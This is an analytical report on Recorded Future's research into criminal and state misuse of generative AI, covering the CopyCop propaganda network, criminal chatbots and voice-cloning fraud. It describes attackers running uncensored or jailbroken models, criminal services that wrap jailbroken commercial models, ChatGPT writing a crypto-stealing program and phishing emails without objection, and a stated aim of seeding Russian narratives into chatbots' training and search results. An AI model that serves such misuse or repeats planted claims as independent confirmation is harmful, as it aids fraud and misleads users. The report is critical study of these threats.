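# Recorded Future's reporting on the malicious use of generative AI

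## Recorded Future and how its researchers judge evidence

Recorded Future is an American company that sells threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, collected and analysed so that organisations can prepare for them. Mastercard has owned it since December 2024. Its research unit, Insikt Group, has published reports since January 2023 on how criminals and governments misuse generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code, images or sound on request. Many of the reports concern large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can write prose and computer code. The reports cover malware, fraud, influence operations and deepfakes. Influence operations are coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images that pass for a real person.

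People mostly cite these reports for two conclusions. The first is that AI is a force multiplier, which makes attackers' existing methods faster, cheaper or easier without creating new ones. The second is that open-weight models limit how much misuse AI companies can prevent. Developers publish these models' parameters so that anyone can run and change them, and when attackers run one on their own machines, no provider can watch or block what they do. How far to trust either conclusion depends partly on what Insikt Group can see, how it reasons from that evidence, and who pays for the work.

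### The business and its owners

Recorded Future sells access to a large searchable database, along with alerts, risk scores and written reports. If an unfamiliar internet address contacts a bank's network, for example, the company's risk score for that address helps an analyst decide whether to investigate, or lets the bank's equipment block it automatically. Other products watch for stolen passwords, insecure suppliers and payment-card fraud. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Truvé (2024) reported more than 1,800 clients, including at least 46 national governments, and annual recurring revenue above $300 million. Insikt Group had more than 80 analysts at the time.

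Staffan Truvé and Christopher Ahlberg, both computer scientists from Gothenburg, founded Recorded Future. Ahlberg's idea was to treat the internet as the data set, according to Mastercard's *Startup vibes, classic rock and the future of cybersecurity*. He filed the first patent application in 2007, and the founders incorporated the company in 2009. That year Google Ventures, IA Ventures and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, invested the first $2.2 million, Sifted reported. Early customers included investors who traded on data. The company entered the threat-intelligence market in 2012 and launched Insikt Group in May 2017.

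In May 2019 the private equity firm Insight Partners bought the company for $780 million, according to Recorded Future's *Our Story*. Mastercard announced on 12 September 2024 that it would buy the company for $2.65 billion, and Mastercard (2024) reported the purchase complete on 20 December. Recorded Future continues to operate as a separate entity.

Mastercard wanted help against fraud, which often starts with a break-in at an online shop long before anyone misuses a card. In October 2025, Mastercard (2025) introduced Mastercard Threat Intelligence, which combines its own payment data with Recorded Future's data. The service alerts banks when criminals make small test payments with stolen cards, and it tracks skimmers, malicious code that copies card details at the checkout. Mastercard said that six months of market testing had helped partners take down malicious domains that had affected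 nearly 9,500 shopping sites. It estimated that those domains were linked to $120 million in fraud, a figure that does not measure how much fraud was prevented.

### From web pages to dated events

Recorded Future's original technology long predates LLMs. Ahlberg (2013), in *Information Service for Facts Extracted from Differing Sources*, described a database that stores each fact with an identifier and the time at which it occurs. Software picks out the people, companies and actions in a sentence, then works out a date. One example is an article about a barrage of shareholder lawsuits expected against Yahoo "next week", which the system records as a scheduled future fact for the following week. The system ranks a report in a reputable newspaper above the same report on an unknown blog. Ahlberg's suggested uses went well beyond security and included automatic share purchases and a Facebook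 yearbook of who had dated whom.

When the patent was granted, Recorded Future (2013) advertised the engine as a way to answer questions such as where Barack Obama would be the following week or when protests would next occur in Egypt. By 2015, the collection had grown to more than 700,000 sources and 11 billion time-tagged facts, according to Truvé's *The Web Intelligence Machine*.

For cyber security, the engineers built the system to recognise malware names, software vulnerabilities and the digital fingerprints of files. Truvé (2016) explained in *Temporal Analytics for Predictive Cyber Threat Intelligence* that the system records a cyber attack only if the text identifies at least an attacker or a target. It stores each mention with its source, its publishing time and a separately derived event time, so an analyst can look up what people had written by one date about a later one. On 31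 March 2015, for instance, the database held a record of an attack on Israel that the hacker collective Anonymous planned for 7 April.

An entry of this kind records that somebody wrote something. If ten sites copy one rumour, the system counts ten mentions, so a person has to judge what evidence supports them.

The same caution applies to the company's early machine learning. Truvé described a classifier that predicts which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, using a data set of 7,528 vulnerabilities from 2010 to 2014. It was right 83% of the time. Attackers had exploited 82% of the vulnerabilities it flagged, and it caught 84% of all the exploited ones. But the data set held equal numbers of exploited and unexploited vulnerabilities, which makes the results look better than they would in practice. Based on these figures, the classifier wrongly flags about 18% of unexploited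 vulnerabilities. If attackers exploited only one vulnerability in twenty, roughly four out of five warnings would be false alarms.

### LLM products and the "Malware Turing Test"

Recorded Future reports on the misuse of LLMs and also sells a product built on one. In April 2023 it launched Recorded Future AI, which combined an OpenAI GPT model with Insikt Group's work and more than 100 terabytes of collected data. The product automatically writes assessments of the threats a customer faces.

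More AI products and marketing followed. Forrester's *Recorded Future Predict 2025* (2025) noted that the keynote at the company's October 2025 conference included the "obligatory buzzwords" of AI and autonomy. The products still do not act on their own. Colin Mahony, the chief executive, said in Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews* (2025) that the company leaves repairs to the customer because people are not yet comfortable with automating everything.

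Recorded Future (2025) made its boldest claim on 29 April 2025, when it announced that its new Malware Intelligence product was the first system of its kind to pass the "Malware Turing Test". The name refers to the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Malware Intelligence processes more than 1.5 million malware samples a day and lets analysts search them in plain English. It also writes detection rules in YARA, a language for describing patterns in malicious files. The company says these capabilities together match or surpass expert human analysts.

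The announcement contains no test procedure, score or outside judge. It reports 65% faster threat identification and 63% faster alert triage, but gives no baseline or method. On that evidence, the company named and set the test itself, then declared that it had passed. The phrase is an advertising slogan and isn't citable as a measurement.

### Four kinds of claim

Insikt Group's own reports are more careful, but they mix four kinds of claim that deserve different amounts of trust.

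An observation is something that analysts saw or counted, such as forum posts, web domains or malware samples. A typical example comes from Recorded Future's *2026 State of Security* (2026), which reports that Insikt Group identified 289 new variants of ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until someone pays), 33% more than the year before. Another analyst with the same access and the same definition of "new" could repeat the count. The count still needs interpretation, because most of the variants came from leaked code and ready-made building kits, and total ransom payments fell.

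An experiment is a test that the company's own staff run. In March 2024, for example, they tested four malicious uses of AI with off-the-shelf and open-source models. A successful test is good evidence that something was possible with the tools of that date, but no evidence that any criminal has done it.

Attribution is a judgement, held with a stated degree of confidence, about who is behind an operation. Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats* described "China-linked" operators spreading deepfake videos of politicians in the Philippines and Canada who were perceived as critical of China. Analysts can observe that a video exists and that certain accounts spread it, but "China-linked" is an attribution, which usually rests on clues such as shared servers or reused text that outsiders can seldom check in full. Readers can miss an attribution when it is part of a name's definition, as with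 CopyCop, Insikt Group's label for a Russian network of fake news sites that uses LLMs.

Recorded Future also makes forecasts. *AI drives shift to persistent, low‑level cyber conflict* (Knowles, 2026) reported that the company expects hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) and influence networks to use AI in 2026 to flood the information environment with exaggerated claims. Readers can check a forecast after the year ends only if it was specific enough to be wrong, and it is hard to see what outcome would prove this one wrong.

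Recorded Future qualifies its attributions and forecasts with words like "likely" and "almost certainly", which have narrower meanings in its reports than in ordinary speech. The convention comes from US intelligence agencies, and Insikt Group's reports have cited the agencies' 2015 standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203. In that standard, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99%. If the analysts are well calibrated, 20 to 45% of the things they call likely will turn out false, so omitting "likely" from a quotation changes the claim considerably. "High confidence" and "low confidence" refer instead to the quality of the underlying information, so an analyst can call something likely with low confidence.

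Analysts assign these percentages by judgement and do not calculate them from a set of similar cases. In the *2026 State of Security*, Recorded Future judged that Russia would "likely" intensify disruptive cyber operations against Ukraine, which later events can confirm or refute. It also judged that Russia's negotiating terms "almost certainly" reflected a strategy of prolonged pressure, but this is a claim about motive and will stay untested unless information leaks from the Kremlin.

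### How reliable are the reports?

A dispute from 2014, three years before Insikt Group existed, illustrates how the company inferred causes from the timing of events. Edward Snowden began disclosing secret American surveillance programmes in June 2013. In May 2014 Recorded Future published the first part of "How Al-Qaeda Uses Encryption Post-Snowden". Its timeline placed the launch of three new encryption tools by al-Qaeda and its breakaway group ISIS within four to five months of the disclosures. A second part followed on 1 August, the same day National Public Radio (NPR) broadcast the company's claim of "tangible evidence" that Snowden had harmed national security.

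Glenn Greenwald, who had reported on Snowden's documents and so had a stake in the matter, objected in *The Intercept* with Andrew Fishman that the company had not proved that the leak caused the change. They were right on the logic, because the timeline established only the order of events. To infer a cause, one would want to know how often such tools had appeared before June 2013, or to hear from the people who wrote them. Another possible explanation is that ISIS was breaking with al-Qaeda in those months and, as a new organisation, may have wanted its own software anyway. None of this rules out that Snowden's disclosures played a part. But a system built to put events on timelines makes it easy to mistake sequence for cause, and anyone who notices that some type of attack grew after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 could make the same mistake.

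The company has also offered stronger evidence than this. In November 2017 it argued that China's Ministry of State Security was influencing the country's public database of software vulnerabilities to cover up espionage. In March 2018 it presented evidence that the Chinese government had altered the original publication dates. Altered dates are much harder to explain as coincidence than a cluster of launches, though the ministry's exact role remains an inference.

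A more general concern is that Recorded Future earns money when organisations worry about attackers, and its research doubles as publicity. Several chapters of the *2026 State of Security* end with a section headed "How Recorded Future Can Help". Yet in the foreword Levi Gundert, the company's chief security and intelligence officer, wrote that 2025 "was not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations". Insikt Group had built AIM3, its five-level scale for AI malware, "to separate hype from signal", and found that most observed use was at an early stage.

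That fits poorly with the company's own sales material. In its April 2025 announcement, Recorded Future warned that attackers were rapidly weaponising AI and automation to modify malware, and cited as an example the more than 70 ransomware variants that had emerged in late 2024. Ten months later, Insikt Group traced most of the 2025 variants to leaked code and building kits. Where the two disagree, the researchers' account deserves more weight, because a company that sells defences has less to gain from playing a threat down.

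Recorded Future does benefit from criticizing the industry's exaggeration, though, because the criticism sets it apart from its rivals. Its identity products also address the danger that Gundert emphasized instead of autonomous attacks, which is deception that defeats identity checks. The criticism is therefore only partly against the company's interest, which makes it weaker evidence than a statement wholly against interest.

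### Ahlberg, Russia and The Record

Press coverage often presents Ahlberg as the voice of the company, and older pages still call him its chief executive, but Mahony took over that post in September 2025. The company still calls Ahlberg a co-founder in its publicity, and he became a strategic adviser to the security-testing firm Pentera in November 2025 (Pentera, 2025). While still chief executive, he discussed how AI is changing both attack and defence on a podcast episode, *Inside the Dark Web, AI and Cybersecurity with Christopher Ahlberg* (Biewald, 2025). Commenting on the 2026 report, he told the press that adversaries are "logging in, not hacking in", meaning that they use stolen credentials more than technical exploits. His comment did not mention AI. In the same article, Knowles attributes to Gundert the remark that AI is "scaling deception" rather than mounting autonomous attacks.

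In December 2024, two days before Mastercard completed its purchase of Recorded Future, Russia declared the company an "undesirable organization". The status bans an organisation from working in Russia and exposes people there who take part in its activities to prosecution. The designation shows that the Russian authorities regard the company as an opponent, and they had several possible reasons. The company had signed a cooperation agreement with Ukraine's digital ministry two years earlier, its first investors included the CIA's investment arm, and it publishes regularly on Russian hacking and propaganda. A government can resent both accurate and inaccurate reports, so the designation is not evidence for or against any particular attribution. It may make Russian sources harder to find.

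Recorded Future also owns The Record, a free news site without advertisements that it launched in August 2020. The site's editors describe it in *About Us* as a separate and editorially independent organisation. In the Associated Press' *Recorded Future CEO on cybersecurity firm's journalistic aim* (2022), Ahlberg said that he had never told the editor what to write, and that the stories go into the paid service, where customers can cross-check them against the company's research. The Record, in turn, promised in its launch letter that many stories would draw on the Recorded Future platform. Dina Temple-Raston, who reported the al-Qaeda story for NPR, now hosts The Record's podcast. None of this suggests that the company interferes with the journalism, but readers should not count The Record's coverage of an Insikt Group finding as a second confirmation.

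Much of the site's AI coverage relays other organisations' findings, which can add useful evidence. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) described a covert Russian campaign in Latin America and seven fake journalists run from Iran, both of which OpenAI had found among its own users. OpenAI's investigators thought the operations closely resembled those from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer that conclusion, but it based the conclusion on account records that Insikt Group cannot see.

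## AI in covert influence operations

When capable text models appeared, many people expected large amounts of convincing propaganda. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* cites the World Economic Forum's 2024 report, which named false information, magnified by AI, as the greatest short-term threat to the world. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 papers and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI harms the information environment, and only nine claimed to measure impact.

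"Impact" can mean an operation's output (how much content it produces), its reach (how many people see the content) or its persuasion (whether the content changes what they think). A site can publish thousands of articles that nobody reads, and a million people can watch a video without believing it. In its reports on CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, Insikt Group mostly counted output, with some figures for reach and none for persuasion.

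### How CopyCop made its articles

Researchers at Clemson University found the network first, and the New York Times reported their findings on 7 March 2024. Insikt Group investigated the network that month and described it in Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). The report identified twelve websites, most of which posed as American, British or French news outlets, with names like the Boston Times and the London Crier.

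The operators copied articles from real outlets, including Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde, and the Russian site Gazeta.ru. They then used an LLM to translate the articles and rewrite them with a political slant. New articles went up about once an hour, so Insikt Group judged that the operators had very likely automated part of the work. By March 2024 the sites had published more than 19,000 articles. This is a running total, though some secondary accounts give it as a monthly figure, and it excludes DCWeekly, an older site in the same network.

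The operators exposed themselves through careless mistakes. Some articles contained the phrase "an AI language model", which chatbots use to describe themselves. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site still included the instruction to the model to rewrite the text from a conservative standpoint against the Macron government's liberal policies. Another leftover note listed who should look good (Trump, Russia) and bad (Biden, the Democrats). Some image files had Cyrillic names that matched Gazeta.ru headlines.

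These traces are about as direct as evidence of LLM use gets for the articles that contain them. Insikt Group extrapolated to the rest from shared sources and posting patterns. That is reasonable, but nobody outside the network knows what share of the 19,000 articles an LLM wrote.

The sites also published a smaller number of invented stories that Insikt Group thinks people wrote. One claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought Highgrove House, King Charles's former residence, for £20 million. A single social media post about it got more than 250,000 views in 24 hours, the most impressive reach figure in the report.

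### Who ran the network

John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016, ran DCWeekly. Other domains in the network shared a security certificate with that site, and one traffic-counting tool tracked all twelve. A fake BBC site attacked a BBC journalist who had reported on Dougan, and the network's video platform hosted clips from Dougan's YouTube channel. Dougan publicly claimed to own the new domains but denied that they belonged to a Russian influence operation.

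Insikt Group said only that there was "a realistic possibility" that the Russian state supported or oversaw the network. One server was on a Moscow telephone company's network, Russian embassies and covert Russian networks promoted the stories, and the themes suited Russian policy, but a government can promote a useful story that it did not commission. Insikt Group wrote in the summary that the network was "likely" operating from Russia and in the section on attribution that this was "very likely", which are separate levels of probability in the standard that the company follows.

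The Washington Post and the US Treasury later provided stronger evidence that supported Insikt Group's cautious judgement of May 2024. They linked Dougan to a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which reportedly helped pay for his AI servers.

### From twelve sites to three hundred

CopyCop's operators registered nearly all of 120 new domains in the three days after Insikt Group published its first report on them on 9 May 2024, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The new sites listed 1,041 invented journalists, usually ten per site, whose AI-written biographies repeated phrases like "is an accomplished journalist". The operators also removed the traffic counter that had helped to expose them, which left them without detailed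 figures on their own audience.

Reach had not kept pace with the enormous growth in output. By early June, the AI-written articles had received "little to no amplification on social media", except for those on one new French site. The hand-made stories did significantly better.

The operators next expanded to Germany. They began registering German-language sites nine days after politicians announced the date of a snap election, and eventually had at least 94, according to *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025) by Recorded Future's Insikt Group. Most sat idle until 7 January 2025, when 74 of them published 443 posts.

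By September 2025, Insikt Group had found at least 200 more CopyCop websites and put the year's total at over 300, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The network had also begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili and targeting Canada, Armenia and Moldova. The total overstates the number of separate outlets. The appendix lists about 140 French addresses, but more than 30 are mirrors of other sites in the network. Of 35 new American-themed sites, only six had carried an original CopyCop story or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

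Insikt Group nevertheless called the network's impact "significant", referring to its reach. Pro-Russian influencers spread some of the stories across several platforms, and a few entered mainstream political debate. Insikt Group said CopyCop's stories routinely reached 3 or 4 on the six-point Breakout Scale, with a precedent for 5. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a 1 means that an operation stayed within one community or platform, and a 6 means that it triggered a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. The scale does not measure persuasion, and Insikt Group did not publish scores for individual stories.

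This is compatible with the weak figures of June 2024, because the stories that spread were mostly the targeted ones. The bulk AI articles make a website look like a working newspaper, so an invented scandal seems to come from a real news outlet. AI thus indirectly helps these scandals spread, but nobody has measured how much less they would have spread from a site without the bulk articles.

### Self-hosted models

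In 2024, the leftover text suggested that the operators were using OpenAI's models. By September 2025, Insikt Group judged that they were very likely using their own servers to run altered versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that no longer refused requests.

The evidence for self-hosting is good. It includes the Post's findings, the Treasury's findings, and a login page for a private chatbot on a domain tied to Dougan. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" Llama model and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train on. In a later French television interview, code for running a local model was visible on screen.

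Insikt Group's identification of the exact model is closer to a guess. The group started from a model-generated message left in an article, which gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, although such messages often get this date wrong. It then picked the two most popular uncensored versions that roughly fitted.

Self-hosting had drawbacks. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and the sites kept publishing text that revealed the use of AI. One "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine ended with a note explaining the aims of "this rewrite". But these were small models from 2024, and much better open-weight models have come out since, so these problems may not have lasted.

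### Propaganda written for chatbots

At the same round table, Dougan said the articles were also meant to get Russian narratives into AI models. Models might be trained on the articles or find them when searching the web. Insikt Group pointed out that a chatbot could find the same false claim on a CopyCop site, a pro-Russian journalist's page and an African news site, and treat these as separate confirmations.

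If CopyCop's stories influence chatbots, they matter even when no human reads them, and the 29 unnoticed American sites are more useful than they appear. Insikt Group did not test for this influence. A good test would be to ask chatbots about claims that only the network had published and count how often they repeat them. Until someone does this for CopyCop's stories, the network's influence on chatbots remains unproven, though it is a stated aim and a plausible risk.

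### What AI changed at DCWeekly

A count of CopyCop's articles cannot show how many the operators would have published without AI. DCWeekly provides better evidence because it switched to AI on a known date, so researchers can compare its output before and after. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators also seem to have used AI to score articles for importance, to help them choose which to use.

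After the site switched to AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers used the site's busier months as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have inflated the increase. They had no similar site without AI for comparison, and they acknowledged that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time.

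The researchers also concluded that coverage became broader, but their evidence for this is weaker. They used a statistical model to sort the text into 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of each article, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article about a single topic scores zero. The average rose by about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45, though they called this almost double. More importantly, entropy measures the mix of topics within each article, so a site that covered all 28 topics in single-topic articles would still score zero. The wider range of outlets that DCWeekly copied from is better evidence of breadth.

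To measure persuasion, the researchers surveyed 880 American adults. They used twenty DCWeekly articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after, and asked readers to rate their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the website about equally credible whichever period the articles came from (P = 0.513).

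So AI let the site publish far more with no detectable loss of persuasiveness, though the experiment compared only ten older articles with ten AI-written ones and could have missed a small loss. The older articles were mostly copied from other outlets, so the AI was matching existing partisan journalism, which makes the result more impressive. But participants read the articles because a survey asked them to, and they answered immediately, so the experiment did not measure reach or how long the effect lasts. If hardly anyone shares the AI-written articles, as Insikt Group found at CopyCop's new sites in June 2024, publishing 2.4 times as many will not change many minds.

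DCWeekly's biggest success again came from a carefully crafted lie: that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media.

### Doppelgänger, deepfakes and elections

Doppelgänger, a Russian operation best known for cloning the websites of real newspapers, shows that publishing a lot of content achieves little on its own. Insikt Group's December 2023 report covered its AI-generated content and how it disguised its web addresses. By February 2025, Doppelgänger had launched seven new German-language news brands and was still posting through masses of fake accounts, but Recorded Future found minimal views and interactions. CopyCop did better because influencers with existing audiences shared its stories.

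Ten days before the German election of 23 February 2025, Insikt Group judged that Russian operations had "very likely not meaningfully altered voter behavior". This claim about persuasion rests mostly on how many people saw the content. The inference is sound for content with few views, but weaker for exceptions such as a fake video disparaging the American aid agency USAID, which got millions. Insikt Group attributed that video to Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned operation that also clones voices with AI. The report contains no survey of people who had watched the video.

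The company's warnings about 2024 had been stronger at first. In March 2024, after running its own tests and estimating how much cheaper AI made influence content, Insikt Group forecast that influence networks would use AI to produce more material and tailor it to particular audiences, as CopyCop was already doing. In May it wrote that CopyCop had "likely demonstrated the viability of AI-generated disinformation at scale", which was true of the amount CopyCop produced. Within seven weeks, by late June, Insikt Group had sensibly corrected its view. It now expected networks like CopyCop to attract little attention before the American election, and thought targeted content would matter more.

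The most serious electoral consequence Insikt Group cites from that year is the cancellation of Romania's presidential election after fears of Russian interference. Insikt Group does not attribute the cancellation to AI.

The deepfakes of the period were modest too. In June 2024 Insikt Group examined a CopyCop video in which a man falsely claimed that a student had died in French police custody. He blinked three times in nearly three minutes, while a person would normally blink more than 30 times in that time. The video had about 13,000 views. Another, in which a fictional German journalist attacked the president of the European Commission, had 2,700. Insikt Group said it was hard to tell how much of CopyCop's video material was AI-made.

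### Chinese operations and OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI has found similarly small audiences for Chinese operations. None of the five operations in an early report, including the Chinese network Spamouflage, scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described accounts of Chinese origin that used invented American personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins. The campaigns tried to exploit opposition to new data centres in the United States, and OpenAI rated them 1 and 2. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI is not a neutral party, since it wants to build data centres. But the low ratings are more believable because OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving the opposition, even though it would have gained from presenting its opponents as dupes of China.

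In October 2026, OpenAI gave much higher scores to two operations, which its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* called "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Dark Clark, the Russian operation, got a 5 and Bogus Bylines, the Iranian one, got a 4. These were the first operations that OpenAI considered high-impact.

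Dark Clark ran a fake think tank in Latin America under an AI-made persona called Mia Clark. During protests in Bolivia, it released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz, which the government denied. Denials like this one, along with fact-checks, helped earn the operation its score of 5. They are good evidence that a story travelled far enough to worry officials, but they don't show how many Bolivians believed it. The Iranian operation scored a 4, although the almost 100 articles it placed in roughly a dozen real outlets often drew few comments or reactions.

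An operation can also receive high ratings without AI doing most of the work. Antoniuk reported that much of the think tank's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. In June 2024 Insikt Group had forecast that LLMs would likely make traditional "troll factories" obsolete, but two years later the most successful operation that OpenAI had caught still had paid employees.

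OpenAI knew about the payroll because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses that discussed wages, hiring and firing. These details led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably controlled the think tank. The reports also revealed influence campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). An outside observer such as Insikt Group can find domains, shared servers and published posts, but cannot normally read an operation's internal paperwork.

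AI providers also have limited visibility, especially into what happens after text leaves their systems. In October 2024 OpenAI rated an operation called Stop News a 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI (2025) later acknowledged that VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, and other outside researchers had shown that the partnerships were probably fictional. Operators also switch between models, so one company may see only part of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese operator doing this. When CopyCop's operators generate text on their own servers, no provider sees any of it, and investigators have to rely on what the network publishes, what it leaves exposed online and what Dougan chooses to say.

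## AI in malware, criminal chatbots and impersonation fraud

Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot* (2023), Insikt Group's first report on generative AI, was about crime. It came out on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote parts of the report, including a background passage that wrongly dates the chatbot's first release to 2019. The report is now mostly of historical interest, but some of its judgements still hold.

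### What criminals did with ChatGPT

Insikt Group found about 1,582 references on criminal forums to people discussing or sharing malicious code from ChatGPT, but most of the threads on ChatGPT-written malware were speculation with no code attached. The analysts thought that most of the people posting had little technical skill. Some were trying to cheat other criminals. One forum member advertised a bot for inflating SoundCloud play counts, but it was a very basic script. Others claimed to make more than $4,000 a day by passing off ChatGPT's work as their own on freelancing sites, which the analysts considered possible but probably exaggerated.

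Some of the code seemed to work. One forum member shared a program that replaces a cryptocurrency address the victim has copied with the thief's, so that the thief receives the payment. The analysts asked ChatGPT for a similar program and got one without objection. They also had ChatGPT write phishing emails, which lacked the language mistakes that often give such emails away. But much of the code on the forums resembled code that anyone could already download, and Insikt Group expected most antivirus products to catch it.

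Insikt Group concluded that criminals with limited skills were a more immediate danger than governments, because ChatGPT gave beginners working examples and tutorials. This is plausible, since intelligence services already employ programmers. However, the analysts were looking at criminal forums, where government hackers have little reason to discuss their work, so they were bound to see more criminals.

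Recorded Future's modest view of the code and its warning about fluent phishing have held up, but its ranking has held up less well. By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China using Google's Gemini model at every stage of their operations. Skilled people also seem to get more out of AI. Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives* contrasts forum members, who struggled with improvised prompts, with the creator of the VoidLink malware, who used AI agents as professional developers do and alone matched the output of a whole team. Check Point expects the gap to close because the better methods are public.

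Recorded Future's *Generative AI*, a slide presentation, includes two examples of criminals using AI without success. One used an AI app to write destructive scripts, but they could not effectively encrypt or wipe files. Another asked the chatbot Grok for help flooding websites with traffic and got an invented list of suppliers.

### What a laboratory test can show

When Insikt Group's analysts reproduced the criminals' code, they showed that ChatGPT could write it for people who already knew what to ask for. They did not test whether a beginner could produce such code faster with ChatGPT than by copying public code, and they would need that comparison to show that ChatGPT lowers barriers.

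*Adversarial Intelligence*, Recorded Future's March 2024 report on its own tests of malicious uses, has a similar limit. The staff did not train the models further, so criminals could have had the same tools. But a real attacker also has to reach a victim, avoid detection and get paid, and may have an older method that works just as well.

The report's best-known estimate is that AI makes influence content a hundred times cheaper to produce. The saving on a whole operation is smaller, because writing is only one of its costs. If writing takes up a tenth of the budget, making it a hundred times cheaper saves just under 10% of the total. The CopyCop network also produced articles cheaply in bulk, but hardly anyone shared them in 2024.

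### Criminal chatbots

Criminals can also buy chatbots that sellers advertise for hacking and fraud. WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkBARD were early examples. In February 2026, Recorded Future described many early products as short-lived, fraudulent or merely a front end for somebody else's model that had been jailbroken, meaning its safeguards were bypassed.

Three more criminal chatbots appeared in 2025: Nytheon AI, Xanthorox AI and GhostGPT. Nytheon and Xanthorox look more professional. They work like ordinary subscription software, handle more than text, and carry ethical disclaimers meant to reduce scrutiny. But Insikt Group found that criminals could do everything the three chatbots can do by bypassing the safeguards on a commercial or open-weight model.

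On the same day, 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) provided good evidence for this in the case of Xanthorox. Its seller advertised it as a custom AI that ran on private machines, but Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts they had identified. Xanthorox was therefore not a separate model, although Recorded Future's key findings had counted it among three new "malicious large language models".

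An AI provider can cut off a service that secretly depends on its model, but could not have done so if the service had run on private machines, as the seller claimed. Cutting off accounts is not a permanent fix, because stolen access keys are sold on a thriving black market.

Products that offer "nothing unique" can still be harmful. Insikt Group was comparing them with what a jailbroken model can do, and a buyer may not know how to jailbreak one. Almost every notable AI tool that Google's analysts saw on criminal forums in 2025 was advertised as helping with phishing, so the sellers clearly think buyers will pay for that convenience.

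### Voice cloning and deepfake fraud

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person's voice to produce new speech in that voice. Paid services rarely cost more than $5 a month when Recorded Future's Insikt Group examined the technology in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023). The analysts uploaded the voices of politicians, celebrities and executives to ElevenLabs, one of the most popular services, without trouble.

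Yet some criminals charged others $1,000 or more for cloned samples. Their customers included people who spoke little English or could not easily open a paid account from Russia and its neighbours. Many buyers were unhappy with the quality, and forums banned several sellers while handling the complaints.

The main technical limit in that report, that voice cloning did not work in real time, has since weakened. In May 2023 fraudsters had to record their lines in advance, so Insikt Group advised people to test suspicious callers with personal questions. By February 2026, Recorded Future was reporting that criminals advertised "near-real time" deepfakes, and that North Korean operatives had used deepfakes to pose as IT workers. The questions may still expose a caller who doesn't know the answers, but a fluent reply no longer shows that the voice is real. The report's other suggestion, to hang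 up and ring the person on a known number, works however good the clone is.

Large voice frauds predate these cheap tools. In March 2019, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and demanded €220,000 from a British energy firm. In early 2020, others imitated a company director and asked a bank manager in Hong Kong to authorise transfers of about $35 million. It can be hard to tell whether anyone used a deepfake. In 2021, two Russian pranksters fooled British and Baltic politicians on video calls by posing as Leonid Volkov, an ally of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Officials blamed a deepfake, but the pranksters denied using one.

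Insikt Group forecast that a major breach in 2025 would "very likely" result either from companies' own use of generative AI or from AI impersonation, and that online business software would probably be involved. It overestimated how soon this would happen. When it reviewed the forecast in February 2026, it found that attackers were using AI and were breaking into such software, but had not yet combined the two much. It suggested that one reason is that people are still very good at these break-ins without AI.

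Nobody has a good figure for how much AI adds to fraud losses. Recorded Future reports that cryptocurrency scams cost victims nearly $10 billion in 2024, and that compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar run many of these scams with coerced workers and AI impersonation tools. But the $10 billion includes scams that would have worked without AI.

### Where the 300% figure comes from

The same February 2026 report states that synthetic identity document fraud rose by 300% "in Q1 2025 alone". The figure is useful to Recorded Future, whose owner, Mastercard, sells fraud protection, but it came from another vendor.

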